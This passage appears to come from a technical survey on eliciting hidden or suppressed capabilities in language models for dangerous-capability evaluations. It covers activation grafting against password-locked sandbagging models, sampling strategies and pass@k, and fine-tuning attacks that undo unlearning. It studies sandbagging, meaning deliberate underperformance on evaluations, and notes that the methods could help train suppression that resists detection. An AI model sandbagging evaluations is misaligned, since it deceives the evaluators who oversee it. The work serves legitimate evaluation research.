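So a rise under noise doesn't prove that something was suppressing the model's performance, and it seems to be weaker evidence of suppression in larger models. As with gains from fine-tuning, this uncertainty matters less for a danger threshold than for catching a sandbagger, provided that the higher score holds up on new questions and the relevant attackers could repeat the procedure. Evaluators should still be careful about what the score describes, because a high score from fifty specialist models voting on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that one model can guide somebody through a laboratory protocol.

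### Setting one coordinate

Noise disturbs every weight at random. Activation steering can aim at the suppression itself, if the evaluator knows where to find it. A 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, had concluded that steering failed to unlock password-locked models and recommended fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisited that conclusion with a different operation:

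h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

Here h is again a layer's output, and v is a direction of length 1. The product h·v is h's coordinate along v. Subtracting (h·v)v sets this coordinate to zero, and adding t\*v then sets it to a chosen value t\*, whatever it was before. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same.

To find v, Le and colleagues ran about 40 questions through the locked model twice, once with the password and once without. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, averaged the two sets, and took the difference:

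v ∝ mean(h, honest) − mean(h, underperforming).

They then set t\* to the average coordinate of the honest activations along v, separately for each layer in the middle and upper part of the model. Editing every layer at once distorted the computation, so they added up to five layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. On Llama-3-8B, the selected layers recovered all the hidden performance, the same number of random layers recovered 74%, and all the candidate layers together recovered 45%.

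The edit uses the same v and t\* for every question, so it cannot indicate which answer is right. If accuracy rises on questions that were not used to fit the edit, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Ordinary steering adds a vector to the activations without controlling the value they end up at. In one locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate averaged −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved it from one value toward the other, accuracy stayed low, climbed steeply about 61% of the way along, at roughly +31, and then levelled off. Adding 40 units would move a typical locked activation to +12, more than a third of the way, with almost no effect. An experimenter might reasonably conclude that the direction was wrong, when the push was only too weak. Adding 96 units would bring the average activation to the unlocked value, but the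 experimenter has to know that number, and too strong a push can damage the output.

Deleting the coordinate is unreliable because it amounts to setting t\* to 0, which in this model is on the locked side of the +31 threshold. Deletion recovered only about a third of the gap here. In Qwen2.5-32B it recovered 6%, while grafting recovered 94%. In models whose honest coordinate is near zero, deletion works about as well as grafting.

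Le and colleagues compared the methods on eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. The score is the share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance that each method recovered on held-out school science questions:

| Method | Share of the gap recovered | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94 to 101% | Activations from the honest and the locked state |
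| Fine-tuning | 90 to 103% | Correct answers and the ability to train the model |
| Deleting the coordinate | 6 to 101% | The direction v, from the same activations |
| Noise in the weights | 0 to 3% | The weights and an answer key |
| Random direction | 0 to 1% | Nothing further; this is a control |

Values above 100% mean that a model did slightly better than it had with its password. The gaps were between 77 and 98 percentage points, so every locked model must have scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the 32-billion model, whose gap was 98 points, merely scrambling the answers would recover about a quarter of the gap. Grafting recovered far more than that, and noise recovered less. The noise result is hard to reconcile with the large ratios that Tice and colleagues found in their two locked models, though a ratio can be large when the starting score is very low, and the locks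 were different.

On WMDP questions, grafting recovered 97 to 102% of the gap in locked models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights. Le and colleagues also tried grafting on the locked models that Hofstätter's team had released. It recovered 99% and 94% on two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. On a Gemma-2-9B that Le and colleagues had locked themselves, it had recovered 99%. How hard a base model is to unlock can therefore depend on who locked it, and near-perfect recovery on eleven locks from one laboratory probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere.

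### Where a fixed edit fails

Grafting failed when Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking to a password lock. Circuit-breaking is further training that scrambles the model's internal activations whenever the password is missing. Grafting then recovered −11% of the gap, meaning it made the model slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The ability was still there, because the model performed almost normally with the password, and removing the extra training restored the plain lock. The researchers' explanation is that the scrambling happens again each time the model runs, so later layers undo any fixed correction made in earlier ones.

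Multiple-choice scores can mislead, as Le and colleagues' result on a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter's team shows. When they scored only the answer letter the model rated highest, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put real recovery at 35%. A grafted model with a plain password lock wrote as coherently as it did when given the password. Incoherent text would not help anyone build a weapon, so a steered score should count toward a threshold only if the model can still write usable answers.

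Circuit-breaking does not block every method, however. Niyigaba and colleagues tested circuit-broken models based on Mistral. One model's score rose to 61% with a prefill, a short phrase that begins the model's reply and commits it to the correct answer. On the same model, full fine-tuning reached 58% and noise reached 0%. An evaluator who tried only the sophisticated internal methods could miss an ability that a simple prompting trick brings out.

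Grafting is also less dependable outside multiple choice. On code-writing locks, it recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three models specialised for code, but 39% in a general model, which also lost fluency. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train other models to underperform whenever a question looked like part of an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95 to 101% of the gap in these models when the answer was a single letter. When the model wrote out a full answer, the suppression was spread across many tokens, and in three of the four usable runs no edit recovered the ability without spoiling the text.

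### Finding an honest state to copy

Reference-grafting needs recordings of the model being honest, which the researchers could make in these experiments because they had the password. An evaluator without the password would have nothing to record, and one who had it could type it in instead of grafting. Le and colleagues accept that they have not solved this problem. When they estimated the direction without the password, recovery on WMDP fell to about 28%.

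They can reply that very little honest behaviour is enough. Two pairs of recordings recovered 97% of the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five pairs recovered all of it. The recordings also don't need to cover the dangerous subject. A direction fitted on school science restored performance on WMDP questions about as well as one fitted on WMDP. If a model underperforms only when it recognises a test, an evaluator might record its activations while it does its honest best on harmless questions in ordinary use, record them again on similar questions in a test, and apply the difference when the model answers dangerous questions.

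This would work only if the model also held back on the harmless questions. In the main transfer experiments, each lock covered both the subject used to find the direction and the subject the direction unlocked. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, so an evaluator would have no contrast to record on school science. A direction from one kind of suppression also fails on another. The direction from prompted underperformance recovered roughly none of the gap in a fine-tuned lock, so an evaluator cannot tell a model to fail, record the difference, and expect the resulting direction to reveal what training has hidden.

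In *Activation Flow* (September 2026), the same three researchers introduced ActFlow, which starts from correct answers instead of honest recordings. For each of 40 questions, they took the locked model's scores for the four options and set a target with the correct option 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong one. They then searched for a single vector that would move the scores toward these targets when added to the activations for all 40 questions at one layer. They searched in 40 small steps, recalculating at each step how the scores would respond. Finally, they used the altered activations in the graft in place of the honest recordings. With this method, they reached the 85% on new questions, close to the result from fine-tuning.

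The version that hit the targets exactly scored 92% on the 40 labelled questions but only 61% on new ones, while the version that moved only along the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores got 84% and 85%. When Tan and colleagues fitted the vector to a single question in one locked model, the model answered 65 of 100 new questions with the letter of that question's answer. A small edit can evidently memorise answers, so a steered score means little on the questions used to fit the edit. Scores on new questions are better evidence, because 40 answers don't contain the answers to 100 other questions. The edit is also much smaller than the fine-tuning it was compared with, at 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B against about 10 million.

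The ActFlow directions were almost at right angles to the ones from honest recordings. ActFlow also unlocked two models in which a single-layer graft from honest recordings had failed, and one of them went from 2% to 72%. Apparently a model can be unlocked in more than one way, and an honest recording is neither necessary nor always sufficient. ActFlow requires an answer key and full access to the model's internals, and an evaluator who has both can usually fine-tune. It has been tried only on multiple-choice science questions.

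Niyigaba and colleagues dealt with the missing password differently in November. They grouped attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by which heads tend to vary together across questions. They then looked for heads that lose their connections within the group when the model underperforms. Switching off a small share of these heads raised the scores of models instructed to fail. On Mistral-24B, accuracy on a science test rose from about 16% to 60%, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 14%.

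The password-locked models lacked an honest state, so they used the locked model with a prefill as the honest case and the same model without it as the underperforming one. They then trained small adjustments to the selected heads on correct demonstrations. This brought two locked Mistral models to about 52%, compared with 28% and 18% for full fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

That is a weak answer to the objection, because prompting alone could already get past most of the lock. On those two models, the prefill alone had reached 57% and 50%, and five worked examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51%. This is why a substitute for an honest state was available. If no prompt brings out any of the ability, an evaluator has no such substitute, and these are the cases in which an internal method would be most useful. ActFlow is therefore the better reply, although it needs correct answers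 instead of honesty.

Both lines of work could also help someone hide an ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), a related study of how suppression works inside a model, warns that a bad actor could use its account to train sandbagging that resists these edits. Outside attackers gain less because, as Le and colleagues point out, they can graft only onto open-weight models, where fine-tuning already works about as well.

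### Ability and inclination

Steering can make a model more flattering, more cautious or more willing to help, and many published results show changes like these, which aren't evidence of hidden ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights along directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Steering shifted the probability of choosing that answer by about 12 percentage points on average, but the models could already give either answer without it.

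Removing a sandbagging lock also changes the model's inclination to answer badly. A successful graft is still evidence of ability because the model correctly answers far more questions than it would by guessing, and those questions weren't used to design the edit. A change in how often the model complies or agrees is evidence only of an inclination.

Raj's controls are worth copying in either case. To test whether any push of the same size would work, Raj tried a random direction of the same length, which had almost no effect. Raj also tested whether the content of the examples mattered by rebuilding each direction after randomly swapping which answer in a pair counted as showing the behaviour, and the effect again disappeared. A third control used random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did, which is a fairer match than length alone.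 These also did almost nothing. Raj fixed the layer and strength of every edit before the final tests and allowed no further tuning. For a claim about hidden ability, the evaluator would also want to run the whole procedure on a model known to lack the knowledge. If that model's score also rises, the procedure is adding knowledge or exploiting the test.

Steering often reduces a model's general ability. Raj chose settings that were supposed to lower scores on three general tests by no more than 3 percentage points. Of 55 such settings, 40 kept their effect and stayed within that limit on new data. The three tests didn't include school mathematics, where accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only a quarter of the cases. The effects also didn't always carry over to free text, where steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both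 slightly increased it. If a steered model still fails a dangerous task, the steering itself may have caused the failure.

Suppose a developer steers a model away from refusal and its score on biology questions jumps. A helpful-only version might score about as high without steering, so a test for hidden ability should use that version as the baseline. If steering raises the helpful-only version's accuracy on fresh questions, with a random direction and a model that lacks the knowledge as controls, then the developer's earlier score was too low.

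## Abilities that appear when the output is sampled differently

A model that never refuses may still answer a question wrongly nearly every time and correctly now and then. Which answer a tester sees depends on the sampling procedure. Changing the procedure alters neither the weights nor the way the model computes its activations, but it still belongs with the other internal perturbations because it can reveal an ability that the usual output hides. A sampling rule, like random noise, can't give the model knowledge of chemistry. When a different rule produces the correct answer, that answer was already in the model's distribution (all the texts it could write, with their probabilities) but wasn't the usual one.

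### From probabilities to text

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It produces the same answer every time and never reverses an early choice. Random sampling gives different answers on repeated runs, and they vary more at a higher temperature. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The recommended settings for reasoning with the Qwen3 models are a temperature of 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95, according to *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on making such models reason more briefly. Repeated sampling with these settings will never produce an answer that starts with the 21st most probable token.

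The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

p(answer) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A model can give every step of a solution a high probability and still almost never write out the whole solution. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the solution only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time.

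### Ten ways to begin an answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) studied the outputs that greedy decoding misses because it always takes the most probable first token. They worked mainly with base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not to follow instructions. They prompted the models with only a question and a cue to answer it, then took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each.

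One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model of that time, answered $60 under greedy decoding, and several of the alternatives gave 60 too. The answer that started from the tenth token worked through the sum and reached $64, which is correct. To pick it out without an answer key, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in the final answer:

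Δ = average, over the tokens of the final answer, of p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token).

Δ was 0.03 for the greedy answer and 0.99 for the worked one. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, choosing by confidence gave these scores:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Ten ordinary samples, taking the most common answer | 12.9% | 40.6% |
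| Ten different first tokens, choosing by confidence | 25.1% | 63.2% |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models nearly always stated an answer first, and by then it was usually too late to reason. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%, so changing the first token achieved most of what that training did.

A competent tester would still have found this ability, because asking a model to reason step by step brings out much the same thing, and current models reason at length by default. Wang and Zhou think step-by-step prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model already has. On complicated artificial tasks, however, they found few such reasoning paths, and the worked examples in a prompt seemed to teach the method.

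The first token still has some effect on newer models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The version of the model trained with reinforcement learning opens its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. Forcing "Wait" at fixed points, in imitation of the same trained model, cut accuracy to 4.5%, so a clumsy change to the sampling can also hide an ability.

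### Sharpening whole answers

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether better sampling could replace reinforcement learning altogether. They raised the probability of each complete answer x to a power α and rescaled:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

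Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model can give three two-token answers with probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and the last two share a first token, which therefore has a probability of 0.56. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the two possible first tokens by 0.44² and 0.56², so it picks the first answer only 38% of the time, down from 44%. Sharpening whole answers weights them by 0.44², 0.28² and 0.28², so it picks the first answer 55% of the time. Low temperature can therefore favour an opening shared by several less likely answers over the opening of the most likely answer.

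Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximated the result with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]},

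where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. A typical mathematics answer requires about nine times as many tokens as usual. The procedure uses no answer key and no training.

They compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they applied to mathematics problems. These are the results for two of their three models:

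| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Coding (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graduate science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
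| Phi-3.5-mini | Coding (HumanEval) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Graduate science (GPQA) | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

The comparison with reinforcement learning makes the new method look better than it is in places. Reinforcement learning barely improved Phi's mathematics and made its coding worse, so outperforming it there means little. In Qwen2.5-Math, low temperature alone produces about two thirds of the gain that reinforcement learning does on mathematics. GPQA, a multiple-choice test that includes biology and chemistry, is the closest of the three tests to WMDP. Scores on it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points across the three models, but it has only 198 questions, and chance alone can easily shift a score by 3 points. The evidence that this method brings out reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it brings out scientific knowledge.

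Two papers soon made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports matching or beating reinforcement learning with less than a tenth of the original delay. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times, with scores at least as good as the original method's in 13 of 16 comparisons.

The explanation has held up less well. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution. In effect, they search for high-probability text and discard the rest. A crude version of this search, which keeps and copies the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the faster sampler and 63.1% for low temperature. When Talwar and colleagues trained the model to properly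 match the sharpened distribution, it gave very short answers, because short texts have higher probabilities. For danger thresholds, their result means the ability is easier to reach, since an attacker could get most of the gain with a few lines of code.

The gains also shrink on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base and got 73.5% on MATH500, compared with 71.1% for ordinary sampling and 84.4% for reinforcement learning. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which partly explains the smaller gain. On AIME problems the sampler gave no consistent improvement, and more of its answers became repetitive or never reached a conclusion.

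### A 2% chance, a hundred times

An attacker who can ask repeatedly needs no clever sampler. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.02 on each independent attempt, a user who samples k = 100 answers will get at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

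The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model averages 2% over 100 tasks, it may succeed on 2% of tries at each task, or always succeed at two tasks and never at the other 98. In the second case, pass@100 is still 2%. Evaluators therefore have to sample each task many times. They usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

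After 256 failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that p, the chance of success on each try, is below about 1.2%. If p were 1.2%, someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed. But a program that typed random tokens would also eventually write any protocol, so pass@k is meaningful only when k is a number of tries that a real attacker could realistically make.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

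Pass@k is central to a dispute, begun in 2025, that bears directly on whether training elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single try, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics and science test, an original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

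Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, and doesn't add new ones. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every k they tested.

Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. For the hardest AIME problems that the original model solved, they found at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning on a much larger scale, and counted a try only if both the reasoning and the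 answer were right. By that measure, a 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems up to 1,024 tries. The advantage was small or absent on easier tests and on the test where Yue and colleagues had found the 9% gap.

This is a serious objection to the mathematics results, although the checking model also makes mistakes. The original models overtook the trained ones in coding too, and the objection does not explain those results, because a program has to pass a set of automatic tests and guessing almost never works.

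GRPO has a built-in reason to stay close to what a model can already do. It compares each answer's reward r with the average for a group of answers to the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every r is 0, every A is 0, and the problem teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, confirmed the effect in five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed their average pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points. In a second version, a stronger model first supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, and reinforcement learning followed. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by 9.8 points.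 Sixty worked solutions are not many, but they came from outside, so that gain is at least partly teaching.

Skills that a model has only in pieces are harder to classify. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had practised two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could do each part but had never practised combining them did not improve. An earlier experiment, however, found that reinforcement learning could teach the combination. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews both sides and argues that there is no general answer, because the outcome depends on whether the model's attempts ever include a complete solution. That depends on the sampling method and the number of attempts.

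The case that training adds new abilities is stronger when a model acts in many steps and sees the result of each. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning on such tasks stayed ahead of the original models as the number of tries increased, though the advantage shrank when the agents had only a few steps. The trained agents took no better single actions on average, but they were better at recovering from errors. Starting from the same planted mistake in a coding task, the trained agent succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%. The original model gave each of the trained agent's actions a fairly ordinary probability, but complete successful runs were typically about 10⁹⁹ (e²²⁸) times as probable under the trained model. That ratio compares exact texts, and the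 original might succeed in some other way. Still, repeatedly sampling the original model could badly underestimate what training would add on a long task such as breaking into a network.

These experiments used open models far smaller than the leading ones, and much longer training might add more abilities. But both sides agree that reinforcement learning can turn a rare success into a routine one. If a model solves a dangerous task on 2% of tries, anyone who can train it and score its answers can reinforce those successes.

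### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k answers is correct, even when the others are wrong and look just as convincing. An attacker benefits only if they can recognise the correct one. With a perfect checker, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 30% of the AIME problems in 16 tries. When they took the most common of the 16 answers instead, it solved about 17%, compared with 10% for a single try. Majority voting fails whenever a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one, as with the price of the glasses, and OpenAI found that it did not improve results in biology.

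Software exploits are easy to check, because the attacker can install a copy of the target program and run each attempt against it. If 2% of attempts work, finding the first working exploit takes 50 tries on average, and a script can run the tests overnight. A real target may allow only one attempt before its defenders notice, but by then the attacker knows which exploit to use.

A laboratory protocol gives no such signal. A wrong temperature or a missing step may look perfectly reasonable on paper, and the only sure test is to do the work. If each trial takes two weeks, 50 trials take almost two years, and every failure uses up materials and may attract attention. An expert could reject many bad protocols by reading them, but even a good filter leaves a problem when correct answers are rare. Suppose that a reader accepts every correct protocol and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. With a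 2% success rate, the share of accepted protocols that are correct is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

A novice would accept more of the bad ones, and OpenAI's High level for biology is about help to novices.

WMDP can't measure these abilities because its questions are multiple-choice. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries, so pass@10 would be high even for a model with no knowledge of the subject. Using a checker to select the right answer from those tries wouldn't help, because the checker would have to answer the question itself.

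Whether a rare success should count toward a threshold depends on the threat model as well as on the success rate per sample and the number of samples. A 2% success rate at writing working exploits is close to a usable ability for anyone who can test whether each exploit works. The same rate on laboratory protocols counts for much less, unless the threat model includes someone who can identify a good protocol by reading it or running affordable experiments.

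## Unlearned knowledge that returns after fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse leaves the hazardous knowledge in its weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. If it worked, a developer could bring a model below a danger threshold and publish the weights without worrying about what fine-tuning might bring out. Evaluators of an unlearned model also have its score from before the unlearning, a baseline they usually lack, so they know the ability was once there and have to find out whether it still is. A WMDP score near 25% doesn't settle this, because a model would do about as well as guessing whether it had lost the knowledge or could no longer reach it.

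### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

The method that researchers most often use for comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. It needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, for example biology papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set is ordinary text, usually from Wikipedia. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one of its lower layers, and draws a random direction u. Training then repeats three steps:

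1. Run hazardous text x through the model and measure how far the chosen layer's activations h(x) are from a fixed point along u: L_forget = mean of ‖h(x) − c·u‖².
2. Run ordinary text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are: L_retain = mean of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².
3. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two below it to reduce L = L_forget + α·L_retain.

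The number c sets the size of the false activations, and α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. After enough rounds, any text about dangerous viruses produces roughly the same meaningless activations at the chosen layer, and the layers above can't compute an answer from them. The activations for ordinary text stay almost the same. But the training never changes the layers above, so whatever they store about viruses should still be there.

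The first version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance, rather than a random direction. It lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of ordinary virology dropped sharply.

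Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on a larger model, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Neither the classifiers nor the search changed the model's weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that a company runs itself. The company can then reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model, which nobody can do for a model whose weights are public.

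### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well unlearning holds up against people who can change the model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and saved eight versions of the model during each. Adding one version published by other researchers gave them 65 models.

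They tried eleven attacks on the models. Five changed only the prompt, using automated searches or a handwritten introduction. The other six tampered with the model:

- two added a learned change to the activations, at the input or at a later layer
- one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least
- two fine-tuned the model on biology papers, changing either all the weights or a small set of added ones
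- one fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text

Each attack used the same prompt or the same change for every question, so nobody could tailor it to a particular answer.

To compare the methods before the attacks, Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

U = [(drop in WMDP biology score) − (drop in general ability)] / (original WMDP biology score − 0.25).

Half of the general ability measure comes from a conversation test and half from two multiple-choice tests. A perfect method would score 1, and the original model scores 0. These are the results for the version of each method with the highest U:

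| Method | What the training does | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Worsens predictions on hazardous text, protects them on other text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | Pushes activations toward a random direction | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
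| RMU with adversarial training | The same, while disturbing the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations resemble random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | Imitates a model ignorant of the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations at right angles to the originals | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attack | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
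| PB&J | Removes the directions that hazardous text relies on most | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting had the best unlearning score, at 0.96. An evaluator who tried all five prompt attacks on it would have seen the WMDP score rise by two points and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering recovered about 91% of what the model had lost. For ELM, the best prompt attack recovered about 30% of what the model had lost, and tampering recovered all of it.

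TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, with just one of nine runs raising its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text, so little of its usefulness remained. Gradient difference damaged the model's conversational ability just as badly, yet fine-tuning still recovered 42 points.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues report that it undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts restored more than 25 points. Three of the prompt attacks, by contrast, required running the model thousands of times.

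Representation rerouting, also called circuit-breaking, resisted fine-tuning in Le and colleagues' experiments with password locks. Those experiments used different models and training material, and the contrast suggests that an evaluator should not trust a single failed attempt at fine-tuning.

### The methods that give back least

Newer methods have the same weakness. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much each of twelve methods changed the weights' sensitivity to hazardous text, closely related but harmless text, and general text. They then fine-tuned eleven of the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models on 50 documents from the forget set and recorded how many points each model regained.

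RMU looked best on the study's measure because it was the only method that changed the model substantially, left general text unaffected and affected hazardous text more than related text. Its hazardous-knowledge score later recovered by 27 points. Adaptive-RMU, a variant that had lowered the hazardous scores further, recovered by 30. Three methods showed almost no recovery because they had barely changed the model, which still had its hazardous knowledge. Three others recovered by at most about one point, but they had severely damaged the model's general ability. Across all eleven models, those with larger internal changes on hazardous text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65).

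Ataee and Triantafillou used only one strength of attack, and a stronger one would probably have recovered more. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They attacked models protected by ten earlier defences, nine of them forms of unlearning, and every model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions at some learning rate. At the lowest rate, the model protected by TAR still scored 31% after 510 steps, so a developer who had tried only that rate would have thought the defence worked.

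An evaluator who finds that an unlearned model resists fine-tuning should therefore check that the model still writes competently and that the attack was serious.

### Can fine-tuning stand in for prompts nobody has thought of?

Che and colleagues also recommend tampering tests for models whose weights outsiders can't reach. A company that offers a chat service has to worry about jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and it can't test those. Che and colleagues therefore suggest testing a model under attacks more severe than it will face and using the result as a conservative estimate, much as engineers design a building to carry several times the load they expect.

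To check this, the researchers treated their five prompt attacks as if they were unknown. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it also recovered at least as much as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers had not seen.

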